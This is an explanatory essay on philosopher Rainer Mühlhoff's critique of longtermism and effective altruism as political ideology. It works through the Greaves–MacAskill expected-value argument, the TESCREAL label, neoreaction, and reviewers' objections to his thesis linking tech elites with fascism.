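# Rainer Mühlhoff's critique of longtermism and effective altruism as political ideology

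## Who Mühlhoff is and what he is criticising

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician, is professor of ethics and critical theories of artificial intelligence at Osnabrück University in Germany. Readers outside academia know him mainly for a short paperback, *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* (2025), since published in English as *AI and the New Fascism*. In it he argues that an alliance between American technology companies and the far right draws on shared ideas, including effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and time can do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Mühlhoff reads both as part of a political project of technology elites, whereas their defenders present them as positions in ethics.

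Mühlhoff was born in 1982 (phil.COLOGNE, *Contributors Rainer Mühlhoff*) and took up his post in August 2021 after a period at Technische Universität Berlin (Mühlhoff, *News and Dates*). Most of his research concerns data companies and the people whose data they use. One of his main concepts is "predictive privacy". A platform can estimate from a handful of Facebook likes whether a user abuses alcohol, or what the user's politics are. In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) argues that such an estimate can breach a person's privacy even if that person never disclosed the fact. The person can't prevent this by being careful, because the predictive model learns from data other people have given away. With the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, he has proposed "purpose limitation" for trained models, a rule meant to stop companies from reusing a model for purposes other than the one they built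 it for.

He therefore came to longtermism from the study of corporate power over users. The debates in moral philosophy about future generations, to which longtermism belongs, play little part in his earlier work.

### From charity for the poor to the far future

Julian Müller's German essay on effective altruism, *KI wird uns alle umbringen!*, traces the movement to two roots. Its moral idea goes back to the early works of the philosopher Peter Singer. Its practical means came from experimental economics, once economists had begun to test aid projects and could compare each project's results with its cost. This made possible a kind of charity ranking, and effective altruists concluded that donors should support only the most cost-effective programmes in the areas where help does most. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, names the Oxford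 philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill as the movement's founders and calls longtermism an outgrowth of it.

Longtermism is a short step from effective altruism. A donor who ranks charities by results has already accepted that a child's distance from her is no reason to help the child less. Longtermists extend this reasoning to time, holding that a benefit is worth just as much if it comes later. If future people vastly outnumber those now alive, a donor who wants the largest effect has reason to look for it in the future.

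The most careful statement of the position comes from two of its defenders. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, separate an ordinary from a strong version. Ordinary longtermism asks only that we be particularly concerned to ensure that the long-run future goes well. Strong longtermism is the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions, and Greaves and MacAskill split it in two:

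- The axiological claim is about what is best. In a wide class of decisions, the best option is one of a fairly small set of options whose expected effects on the very long-run future are best.
- The deontic claim is about what one ought to do. In a wide class of decisions, the option one ought to choose is in that same small set.

Both claims are about what a person could reasonably expect when choosing, so an unlucky outcome does not make a choice wrong. Greaves and MacAskill use "very long-run" to mean everything after some surprisingly distant date, and suggest 100 or even 1,000 years from now. They treat what happens before that date as little more than a tie-breaker between options that are equally good for the far future.

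Greaves and MacAskill's test case is a woman called Shivani, who has $10,000, wants to improve the world as much as possible and does not mind which cause she supports. They argue first that strong longtermism is true of her decision, then extend it to governments, to people who cannot choose freely among causes and to choices that do not involve money. The difference between strong and ordinary longtermism matters for any critique, because someone who holds the ordinary view can still give most of her money to malaria prevention, while the strong view leaves much less room for that.

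An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. According to heise online's *Missing Link*, a feature on the ideas behind the technology industry, researchers in this field class climate change as "merely" a threat to civilisation and runaway AI as an existential one. Outsiders often find this ranking odd, but it is consistent with longtermist premises because extinction, unlike a catastrophe with survivors, leaves no descendants.

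Longtermists also have aims besides preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill consider speeding up progress, steering humanity towards better lasting conditions if it survives, and funding research into what else might work. They hold that their thesis survives even without considering extinction and space settlement. An objection aimed only at the fear of extinction would therefore miss part of the position.

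### Critique first, norms second

*The Ethics of AI* sets out Mühlhoff's method, which he calls a power-aware ethics. He developed it in opposition to what he sees as the usual approach to AI ethics, which he calls "applied ethics". This approach takes a general moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and uses it in a particular field, as medical ethicists do. He thinks it has reached an impasse with AI, because companies can use it for "ethics washing", a display of moral concern that changes nothing, and because it has no means of confronting the concentration of power in the industry.

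In his alternative, the ethicist begins with critique, asking how a technology or a belief about it came to seem natural, who gains from it, and what part the ethicist plays in it. The ethicist turns to norms only after that, saying what is good or bad and what the law should require. Mühlhoff warns that ethicists who skip the critique risk becoming accomplices of the status quo, and that critique that never reaches a judgement is "politically toothless".

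Suppose a company sorts job applicants with software that misjudges applicants from ethnic minorities more often than others. An engineer will want to correct the error rate. Mühlhoff first wants to know why anyone should build a system that automatically treats people unequally, and whose purposes it serves. He says that bias researchers who only report the errors end up running a free bug-reporting service for the company.

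Mühlhoff argues that no concept of AI is politically neutral, because each one draws attention to some things and hides others. He rejects what he calls "genius AI", the picture of AI as a single autonomous mind that rivals humans, and instead defines today's AI as a project to capture the cognitive skills that people show in their everyday behaviour, by using those people as unwitting parts of a computation. He acknowledges that this definition is political too. He wants a concept that lets people see business models, labour and inequality.

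These general points also apply readily to longtermism. Shivani, the philanthropist in Greaves and MacAskill's example, is the kind of figure Mühlhoff distrusts, a lone moral agent with a sum of money and a list of options. He wants ethicists to ask who benefits from a decision, who gains power through it, and who is heard and who isn't. Greaves and MacAskill ask which option is best, but a critic concerned with power would also ask how one person came to be in a position to choose for everybody else, and why a theory addressed to such people is so popular with the very rich.

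A theory can be true even if it is convenient for a billionaire, so whom it serves is a separate question from whether it is valid. Mühlhoff does not deny this in principle. He defends poststructuralism, the French tradition he draws on, against the charge that it abolishes truth, and says that it examines how truths come about and what effects they have within relations of power. But he gives much more weight to whom a theory serves than to whether it is valid. He recommends viewing AI systems as networks of people and machines because of the critical viewpoint this opens up, and says the view is "not favoured because it is truer". He also writes for a "sympathetic and receptive audience" and does not aim to win over sceptics by analytic argument.

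That is an honest statement of aims, but those aims limit what the method can do against a philosophical opponent. Greaves and MacAskill argue from premises to a conclusion. Showing who profits from the conclusion gives a reader reason to be suspicious, and perhaps to check the premises more carefully, but it doesn't refute any of them. By Mühlhoff's own scheme, the refutation would have to come in the second step, where the critic argues about what is good.

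### What he means by ideology

In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff uses "ideology" more as an informal term than as a technical one. The index has no entry for the word by itself, only for phrases he takes from other writers, such as "Silicon Valley ideology" and "ideological state apparatuses", which comes from the French Marxist Louis Althusser. Readers have to infer the meaning from the passages where he uses the word.

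Althusser held that a society needs more than factories to survive. Schools, media, churches and families must also maintain the dominant ideology by producing people who accept the existing order. In a note, Mühlhoff assigns a similar role to interface design and digital services, which train habits and expectations in billions of users. Elsewhere he agrees with the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli that looking for the secret of AI in the logic of the mind or the networks of the brain is a typical effect of ideology, and that the real source of AI is human labour and social relations. He also calls "solutionism" a dominant ideology. Solutionists take the technology as given and treat its harms as glitches for engineers to repair.

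In all these uses, an ideology makes an arrangement of power look natural or inevitable, and so helps it last. Its believers may be sincere, and users who enjoy a service can sustain an ideology without ever having thought about it.

Mühlhoff disagrees with two other critics of the industry, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the film scholar Nathalie Weidenfeld. They use arguments from the philosophy of mind to try to refute a "Silicon Valley ideology" that reduces the human mind to a mechanism and attributes minds to machines. Mühlhoff accepts their diagnosis and agrees that AI systems are not conscious, but he thinks their refutation doesn't address the main problem. If enough people believe that machines can decide and evaluate, institutions will use them to do so, whatever philosophers have shown. He would rather explain why the belief is so widespread and whose interests it serves.

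In the 2025 paperback, Mühlhoff uses "ideology" somewhat differently, to mean a named doctrine with known adherents. Walli (2025), in a review in the Austrian Journal of Political Science that shares the book's title, *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, quotes its main thesis that the fascist potential of far-right politics grows out of its "synergy with elitist tech ideologies" (in translation), with AI as the pivot between them. Mühlhoff describes these ideologies using TESCREAL, an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for seven related currents, including effective altruism and longtermism. Patrick Mokre, in another review with the same title, reports that the book presents these currents as the "ideological background of the AI hype".

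The two senses of ideology require different evidence. Solutionism is an ideology in the first sense if many people take it for granted and somebody profits from it. Showing that longtermism binds technology investors to a political movement requires evidence that particular people hold the doctrine, or at least use it, and act accordingly. Mühlhoff's method suits the first task well, but on its own it is of limited use for the second, which calls for political history and the study of networks.

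### Where the critique appears

Mühlhoff's critique of longtermism and effective altruism is one chapter of a larger argument about AI and authoritarian politics. He seems to have written no separate paper on either movement. His *News and Dates* list, which runs from 2019 to September 2026, includes articles on predictive privacy, the human labour behind AI, automated grading in schools and the delegation of judgement to chatbots, but none with either movement in its title.

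His critique of longtermism also came late. In December 2023 he gave a talk called "AI – Power – Inequality" in Hamburg at the 37th Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly meeting of hackers and digital rights activists. He announced its subject as cybernetics and "control power", his term for the power to steer people through loops of prediction and unequal treatment. The third part of *The Ethics of AI* has the same theme, so the talk looks more like a forerunner of that book than of his attack on longtermism. The book, which was already in press in 2024, has no index entry for longtermism or effective altruism. In it, however, he objects that scenarios of an AI takeover draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now, an objection he later directed at both longtermism and effective altruism.

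In April 2025, Mühlhoff announced on Bluesky that he had delivered the manuscript of the paperback, a project he said he had begun in November 2024, the month Donald Trump won his second term. Reclam published it on 16 July 2025. According to Walli, the survey of the TESCREAL currents takes up pages 73 to 90 of the 160-page book. Effective altruism and longtermism share those eighteen small pages with transhumanism, rationalism and other currents, though Mokre notes that Mühlhoff leaves out cosmism, one of the seven. Each movement can therefore have received only a sketch, without the detail of a journal article on the ethics of future generations.

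Three further editions came out in 2026. Mühlhoff's page *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam Verlag)* lists a fully updated German edition of 211 pages (12 June) and a French translation from Éditions Agone (11 September). Pluto Press published the English edition, translated by Ali Jones, in November. In the news column beside *Talk Show Guest on NANO Talk (3sat)*, Mühlhoff calls it an updated and expanded version of the German book. Longtermism has become more prominent, at least in the advertising. The announcement for the German original referred to "speculation about salvation or annihilation through AI" and named no doctrine. The publisher's description of the English edition, as printed in Wordery's *AI and the New Fascism*, calls longtermism and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, "speculative phantasms"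 and links them to early twentieth-century eugenics. These are the publisher's words, and Mühlhoff's own may be more guarded.

His public appearances in 2026 dealt mainly with companies and the state. The organisers of re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, announced his talk of 18 May as an argument for democratic control of the AI industry. re:publica's *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff* describes the technology elite's "promises of salvation" and the hope for AGI as distractions from present harm, but does not name effective altruism or longtermism. The newspaper FAZ asked in the headline of its April interview with him whether AI threatens democracy in the United States. In November he appeared on Swiss television to discuss the entanglement of technology companies and the state.

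The book has reached far more people than academic work on longtermism usually does. In May, the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's Social Democrats, gave it the prize "The Political Book 2026". By Mühlhoff's count, it had spent 50 weeks on the magazine Der Spiegel's paperback non-fiction bestseller list by 10 November 2026, 35 in the first edition and 15 in the expanded one. A Turkish translation is due in 2027.

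## His argument against counting future lives

Longtermists reach their conclusion through a short calculation. Mühlhoff's moral objection is to what people could use it to excuse.

### The calculation

The longtermist argument starts from the premise that a life in a thousand years counts for as much as a life today. Some economists instead apply a "pure time preference", which discounts welfare simply because it comes later. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years away is worth about one 21,000th of a life now. If the population stays constant, everything after the first century then makes up only 37% of the value of the future. Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument would not work with such a discount, but they consider a rate of zero fairly uncontroversial and know of no moral philosopher who defends any other. The experts in the survey they cite were more divided, with 38% favouring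 a rate at or close to zero and a median of 1% among the rest.

The next premise is that the future may hold vastly more people than the present. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a quadrillion (10^15) people to come. They give humanity a 1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. They call this estimate conservative because people may settle other solar systems. If people settled 0.01% of the Milky Way's solar systems for a billion years, each with the Earth's present population, 10^24 people would live in total. If that scenario has more than a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected number of future people exceeds a quadrillion.

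The last step uses expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Let t be the length of the short run, say 100 years, and T the length of the whole period. Let ΔS be the average difference per year between two actions during the short run, and ΔL the average difference per year after it. The difference in expected value between the two actions is then

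t · ΔS + (T − t) · ΔL

A 1% chance of a billion years gives the long run an expected length of ten million years, 100,000 times that of the short run. An action that helps the far future therefore does more expected good than the best short-run action if its yearly benefit is more than 1/100,000 of what that action achieves per year this century. Greaves and MacAskill call that "a very low bar".

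Suppose that a top charity saves one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and that we expect 10^24 future lives. A project that cuts the risk of extinction by p for each $100 saves p × 10^24 lives in expectation, so it does as much good as the charity when p is 2.5 × 10^-26. At that rate, spending the world's entire output for a year, roughly $100 trillion, would lower the risk by about one in 40 trillion. If the project does any better than that, the donor should prefer it to the charity.

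### What Mühlhoff objects to

Mokre reports the objection in one sentence of his review. If a life in 1,000 years is worth as much as one today, and spreading through the galaxy leads to more lives, then practically any injustice today is "ethically covered" by faster population growth. The wording is Mokre's own and appears in his summary of the book's account of longtermism, without quotation marks or a page number. The idea is probably Mühlhoff's, because Mokre later lists justifying glaring inequalities by hoped-for technological salvation among the links Mühlhoff draws to historical fascism.

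The objection is a reduction to absurdity. Nobody should accept that almost any injustice is permissible, so at least one premise must be wrong, but the objection doesn't show which one.

Émile Torres, from whom Mühlhoff takes the TESCREAL scheme, had already made a fuller version of the argument in 2023, in Menhard's interview *An odd and peculiar ideology*. Torres fears that people who think on a cosmic scale will come to see any catastrophe with survivors as trivial. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early influence on longtermists, called even the world wars and the great pandemics "mere ripples on the great sea of life". Torres also fears that a believer who sees utopia within reach, and other people in the way, might conclude that killing a million of them is worth it. These examples come from Torres rather than Mühlhoff.

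Mokre's version is wrong about the arithmetic, which doesn't favour faster population growth. If humanity will last a billion years, reaching a better state one year sooner gains roughly one year of that state, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth ten million years. A longtermist should therefore accept long delays in exchange for a little more safety. According to Greaves and MacAskill's summary of his 2003 paper, Bostrom told utilitarians to give top priority to raising the probability that people settle the stars. The objection still holds if "faster population growth" is replaced with "a better chance of a large future", since that could serve as an excuse just as well.

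### Who benefits and who pays

The formula has a single term for the present, ΔS, which averages over everyone. A policy that makes a few people much richer and many slightly poorer can have the same ΔS as one that helps everybody a little. Anyone who shares Mühlhoff's concern with inequality will object to this. A child who dies of malaria because a donor chose to fund a project to prevent extinction instead gains nothing from that project, and nobody can compensate her.

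Greaves and MacAskill reply that they don't need utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total welfare. They say they assume it mainly for "elegance of exposition", and that plausible departures from it are unlikely to undermine their case. One departure is to give extra weight to benefits for the badly off. If the donor in the worked example counts a poor child's life a thousand times as heavily as a future life, the charity's $100 is worth 25 lives instead of 0.025, and the break-even cut in risk rises to 2.5 × 10^-23, which is still minute.

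Refusing to add lives up at all would change much more. Some philosophers hold that we should compare people's claims one at a time, so that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. On this view, a child whom $4,000 would save has a stronger claim to the money than any future person, because the project changes each future person's chance of living by only a minuscule amount. The child comes first, however many future people there might be. Greaves and MacAskill discuss this "non-aggregationism" and think their case still holds, but it is the best philosophical support available for Mühlhoff's complaint.

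However, road barriers and food inspection also lower each person's risk only slightly. A government that never added up small benefits would have to abandon these measures whenever the money could save one identifiable patient. Mühlhoff could hardly accept that, because he wants the state to protect whole populations from diffuse harms.

Torres separately objects that the utilitarian view, which Torres attributes to most longtermists, treats people as "value containers", mere means to a larger total. On this view, creating a new happy person can add as much value as making an existing person happier. Someone who rejects this view can say that a person who never comes to exist has lost nothing. Extinction would still be terrible for those who died in it, but most of the 10^24 lives would no longer count in the calculation. Greaves and MacAskill can still argue for projects that improve life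 for whoever will be alive, but donors would then need a way to improve conditions for thousands of years, which is less plausible than reducing the risk of extinction this century.

### Numbers that decide the result

Repeating the worked example with other population estimates shows how much depends on speculative figures. Torres recalls several estimates in Menhard's interview, from the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1983 calculation to Bostrom's figures for digital people in computer simulations.

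| Scenario | Future people | Break-even cut in extinction risk per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million years on Earth (Sagan) | 5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^-17 |
| 1% chance of a billion years on Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^-17 |
| 0.01% of the Milky Way's solar systems (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^-26 |
| Digital people in the Virgo Supercluster (Bostrom) | 10^38 | 2.5 × 10^-40 |
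| Digital people in the whole universe (Bostrom) | 10^58 | 2.5 × 10^-60 |

Only the quadrillion accounts for the chance that the scenario never happens. Accounting for it in the other rows makes little difference, because the most extreme scenario still dominates the expected total. Someone who gives Bostrom's last figure a one-in-a-trillion chance must still expect 10^46 people.

A longtermist can answer that the conclusion is the same in every row of the table. Even with the estimate of a quadrillion future lives, spending a year of the world's output would only have to lower the risk of extinction by one in 40,000 to save as many expected lives as giving the same amount to the charity. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects only to estimates that assume settling other galaxies or creating digital people.

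It is less convincing about the other number in the calculation, the effect of the $100. Nobody has measured how much a donation reduces the risk of extinction, or whether it might increase that risk. A project that backfires has a negative ΔL, and a vast future then multiplies the harm. The historian Roland Wenzlhuemer, in *Dreaming in millennia*, objects that longtermists' "moral arithmetic" cannot connect an action now to its consequences millennia later. Greaves and MacAskill partly concede the point. They write that the main gap in their initial argument is that it doesn't show that anyone can influence the very long-run future at all, and they spend the longest part of their paper trying to show that someone can.

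Effective altruists have also had doubts about very small probabilities, which they often discuss through a puzzle that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save an enormous number of lives in return. You don't believe him, but if you grant any chance that he is telling the truth, he can name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet the best option in expectation. Most people think you should keep it. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should not take estimates of expected value literally. He proposed that the weaker the evidence for an estimate, the more they should adjust it towards what similar projects usually achieve. In a 2021 revision of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill listed the worry that expected value is too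 "fanatical" about tiny probabilities among the weakest points of their case.

Their position is still better than the mugger's. A disaster may be quite likely even if one donor can barely change its probability, just as a single vote rarely decides an important election. But voters can use polls and past elections to estimate the chance that their vote will count, while a donor who relies on the figure of 2.5 × 10^-26 has no comparable evidence for it.

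### Who does the counting

Mokre's sentence does not cover who chooses the figures. Mühlhoff asks that question about other calculations, as part of his general method. In a talk for the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, reported in heise online's *Philosopher*, he said that when a company collects data, it matters who is collecting it and in whose interest, as well as whether the collection is proportionate. In the same talk, he accused longtermists of anti-democratic tendencies.

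This leads to an argument about future lives that Greaves and MacAskill don't answer. If a charity claims to save a life for $4,000, other people can check by comparing villages that received its help with villages that didn't. Nobody can check a claim about extinction this way, and future people can't object to what others ask for in their name. People who can't check a figure have to trust whoever produced it, and when 10^24 lives are at stake, that person's guess can outweigh any need of the living.

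However, a claim about which option is best does not settle who may choose it. A longtermist can believe in the overriding importance of the far future and still want parliaments to decide. Greaves and MacAskill remark in a footnote that Shivani, their philanthropist, could instead be running a government fund, as long as its remit was simply to maximise the good. Few public bodies have such a remit. Voters and legislators give them narrower tasks, partly so that officials do not decide for themselves what the good is. Mühlhoff's suspicion is reasonable when a donor or an official treats the calculation as permission to act without consulting anyone.

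### Neglect and violation

The phrase "any injustice" covers both leaving people without help and actively wronging them. When Shivani gives her $10,000 to a project to prevent human extinction, she leaves some malaria patients without help, but she violates nobody's rights, or no more than she would by funding an opera house. Torres's imagined killer violates rights on an enormous scale.

MacAskill rejects violating rights for the sake of future gains. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he writes that naive calculations that favour a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when the result would be best. On this view, longtermists may decide where to give, but may not steal or kill to increase the total good.

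However, many people who believe in rights also believe that a right can give way when enough is at stake. Suppose someone would accept a serious wrong to save a million lives, and also accepts the figure of 10^24 future lives. An act that lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-18 then saves a million lives in expectation. That change is too small to detect, yet it would be enough to override the right. MacAskill could avoid this by making rights absolute, or by ruling that remote chances never count against them. Otherwise he has to rely on his practical point that such calculations are nearly always mistaken. Distrusting them is sensible, but it is hard to see why we should do so only when they are used to justify harm, and not to justify moving money away from the poor.

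### Which longtermists the objection reaches

The objection works best against someone who holds strong longtermism as a claim about what we ought to do, adds up lives without limit, and acts on expected value however small the probability. Such a person has no principled way to stop a large enough future from outweighing any present wrong. If she also accepts that people have firm rights, the charge that her view licenses violence fails, but she must still explain why people in need today should nearly always come second to future people.

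The objection hardly applies to ordinary longtermism, which leaves a donor free to put malaria nets first. Critics often overlook this version. A position paper by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that the probability of extinction counts for more than building a hospital. This definition fits only strong longtermism. *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt* (Kremers 2026) faults Mühlhoff's book for mixing up seriously different technology ideologies. Mokre's one-sentence version of the objection also doesn't distinguish ordinary from strong longtermists.

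Effective altruists who give to the poor don't need to count future lives. According to Mokre's summary, Mühlhoff's objection to them is instead that a movement for effective giving soon turned to remaking civil society on technocratic and radical free-market principles.

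## How he links the movements to wealthy donors and authoritarian politics

Mühlhoff's political argument runs from charity to the second Trump administration. Between them, Mokre, who works for the Vienna Chamber of Labour, and the Innsbruck political scientist Walli set out its stages in their reviews of the 2025 paperback:

1. Effective altruists turned from charity to reorganising civil society on technocratic and free-market principles.
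2. Their movement belongs to TESCREAL, a family of currents that share a focus on AGI, an elitist outlook and, Mühlhoff argues, a debt to eugenics.
3. Neoreaction, an anti-democratic current whose adherents want to run states like companies, connects this milieu to the American far right.
4. Investors such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel join the technology industry to the Trump administration through money and personnel.

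### From charity to technocracy

Mokre criticizes effective altruism in only one sentence, without detail. "Technocratic" suits a movement in which analysts rank charities and donors follow the ranking. "Free-market" probably refers to treating donations as investments that should earn the highest return. heise online describes a related principle, "earn to give", under which people who want to do good should make as much money as they can and donate part of it. Sam Bankman-Fried followed it and became a billionaire with his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed in 2022, and a court later sent him to prison for fraud.

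The philosopher Alice Crary makes the case at more length in a talk at Delft, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026). She argues that effective altruists make strategic investment the model for all good giving. A donor who insists on calculable results will prefer bed nets to a trade union, because nobody can say in advance how many lives a strike will save. She also never has to ask how she became so rich. This is a good objection to making calculation the only guide to giving. It doesn't show that effective altruists have reorganised civil society, since buying bed nets has no effect on trade unions. Heise online also points out that many of the movement's projects still deal with global health and poverty.

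According to Mokre, Mühlhoff describes effective altruism as having drifted toward AI. Crary and the development researcher Mollie Gleiberman think there was little drift because the interest in AI was there from the start. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. On her account, its founders came out of an online subculture around Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and aid for the poor gave them a respectable way to gain acceptance. Crary notes that Yudkowsky wrote about "effective altruism" on his blog in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave their movement that name. Crary also notes that Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009.

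The dates show that the founders knew these people and their ideas early on, but not that the founders' interest in poverty was a pretence. Singer's argument for giving to the poor dates from 1972, long before any of the blogs. In Gleiberman's best document, from 2002, the transhumanist James Hughes urges his fellow transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must make new technologies safe and distribute them fairly. Gleiberman treats this as rebranding, but it can also be read as a sincere move away from the libertarian politics that Mühlhoff attributes to the whole family of movements.

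### The TESCREAL family

Gebru and Torres set out their acronym most fully in *The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper of 2024. Besides effective altruism and longtermism, it covers five currents, which Mokre characterises roughly as follows:

- Transhumanists want to "improve" human bodies and brains through technology.
- Extropians believe that intelligent order grows exponentially in human societies, and want to steer human evolution accordingly.
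- Singularitarians expect a single explosion of intelligence and prepare for it.
- Cosmists hold that humanity has a mission to spread intelligence through the universe.
- Rationalists apply Bayesian probability, a method of updating one's beliefs as evidence comes in, to private and political decisions.

The currents share an interest in AGI. According to Mokre, rationalists concentrate on its dangers, longtermists on its supposed inevitability and transhumanists on its possibilities. Walli says they also share a politics, which he describes as radically libertarian, confident that technology can solve social problems, and more or less openly social Darwinist.

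The most serious part of the charge is that these movements inherit ideas from eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL currents back to them through transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Mühlhoff adopts this genealogy. Mokre lists modern eugenics and a fundamental rejection of democratic structures among the main connections Mühlhoff draws between today's technology ideologies and historical fascism. In the description on Wordery, the publisher of the English edition says Mühlhoff shows how the technology elite recasts equality as an "inefficient obstacle" to evolutionary progress.

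A movement's intellectual ancestry alone proves little about what its members believe now, so the link to eugenics needs present-day evidence. There is some for Bostrom, whose 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic" pressures, meaning a decline in inherited ability, among the possible threats, though he added that other developments would make the issue moot long before it could matter. The evidence on effective altruism counts against the link. Its best-known charities try to save as many children as possible in the poorest countries at the lowest cost per life, which a eugenicist would be unlikely to recommend.

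Critics disagree about how much the acronym explains. The journalist David Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, welcomed the paper for exposing links among "crypto-authoritarian ideologies", meaning ideologies whose adherents hide their authoritarianism. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. Though it broadly sides with the critics, heise online calls TESCREAL an "interpretative perspective" on currents that people in Silicon Valley don't necessarily pursue as one worldview.

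### From citizens to customers

Gebru and Torres mainly want to explain why so many people are trying to build AGI. Mühlhoff uses their scheme to explain a political alliance, so he also needs neoreaction, or the "Dark Enlightenment", which is not one of the seven currents. Its main thinkers, the British philosopher Nick Land and the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, reject democracy and equality. Walli reports that Yarvin is drawn to racial theories and eugenics and wants a "CEO monarchy", a dictatorship organised like a company.

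In the design Mokre describes, chief executives rule small autocratic states called government corporations. Only shareholders can vote, by virtue of their power and the wealth they bring. Most residents are customers without rights, though they can presumably leave if they dislike the service.

Mühlhoff sees a similar change in public administration wherever officials hand decisions to AI. Under the rule of law, an office that stops someone's unemployment benefit must give a reason based on that person's own conduct, and the person can contest it. A predictive system instead estimates the person's behaviour from what similar people did in the past. Mühlhoff calls this the move from a decision on the individual case to a "case bet" (*Fallwette*), and says that it turns the citizen into a customer. This part of the argument is his own and fits his earlier work on prediction and privacy. It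 connects AI to authoritarian rule without relying on claims about what billionaires have read.

However, neoreactionaries didn't invent risk scoring, and offices that use it needn't sympathise with them. Democratic governments have bought such systems to save money. People who are given risk scores resemble the customers in Yarvin's theory, which is a reason to worry about the software but only weak evidence that the two have a common origin.

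Mühlhoff draws the connection to politics through specific people. Walli reports that the book names Thiel and Vice President JD Vance among Yarvin's admirers. Thiel has said publicly that he no longer believes freedom and democracy are compatible, though heise online warns against attributing that opinion to everyone critics place under TESCREAL.

These arguments lead to Mühlhoff's thesis on page 11 that "synergy" with elitist technology ideologies gives far-right politics its fascist potential. "Synergy" implies that the two sides strengthen each other, but leaves open whether effective altruists are fascists themselves. On page 35 Mühlhoff calls AI "essentially a technology for the accumulation, securing and exercise of power and control" (in translation).

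### Three marks of fascism

Early in the book, Mühlhoff writes that it isn't his aim to define fascism. On pages 118 and 119 he nevertheless gives three marks by which to recognise it:

- a rejection of democracy and equality
- a readiness to use violence
- the use of technology as an instrument of power

The last of these is unusual, and Mühlhoff supports it with the history of IBM, whose punch-card machines the Nazi state used. Walli thinks earlier theorists of fascism did neglect technology, and credits Mühlhoff with drawing political theorists' attention to a rich, well-connected and partly reactionary technology elite.

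Both reviewers criticize Mühlhoff's definition of fascism. Walli objects that it relies only on essayistic books by Umberto Eco, Paul Mason and Michela Murgia and largely ignores decades of research, including Hannah Arendt's work on the structure of totalitarian power, Emilio Gentile's on politics as a mass religion and Roger Griffin's on the longing for national rebirth. Mokre argues that the definition is too broad to separate fascists from the rest of the right, or even the right from the left, since every government uses technology to enforce its power. Mühlhoff means violence outside the state's monopoly, but this distinction becomes unclear once fascists control the police. Mokre also notes that the definition doesn't mention economic interests, let alone classes.

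In his last chapter, Mühlhoff goes further and describes fascism as a disposition of character and its political effects, rather than a particular political system. This definition makes fascism easier to detect before anyone has abolished elections, but it also makes the word harder to apply rigorously, because historians can examine a regime's laws and militias but have to guess at its supporters' characters.

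By Mühlhoff's own criteria, effective altruists would not count as fascists. They start from the strongly egalitarian premise that everyone's welfare matters equally, even if some of them would leave decisions to experts. Their best-known philosophers reject violence as a means to a better future. Yudkowsky has called for air strikes on "rogue" data centres, but he wants states to carry them out, to stop a technology from being built. The only criterion effective altruists meet is trust in technology, which most modern political movements share. Effective altruism therefore belongs in his argument only if it helps others who do meet the criteria.

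Other reviews were more favorable. Mühlhoff's own page quotes Matthias Dusini of the Viennese weekly Falter, who wrote that Mühlhoff exposes the "questionable ideology" of the AI prophets. The page also lists reviews by Hendrikje Schauer in the newspaper taz, Henri Wagner at heise online and Bastien Dratwa on the social science site Soziopolis.

### Donors and investors

As reviewers describe it, Mühlhoff's book is concerned mainly with investment and state power, and hardly at all with donations. The main example in Mokre's review is Musk, a large investor in AI whom Trump put in charge of the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, an announcement of a Swiss television interview, Mühlhoff (2026) also refers to the growing entanglement of technology companies and the state and to fascist tendencies around influential figures in AI, but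 he doesn't mention philanthropy.

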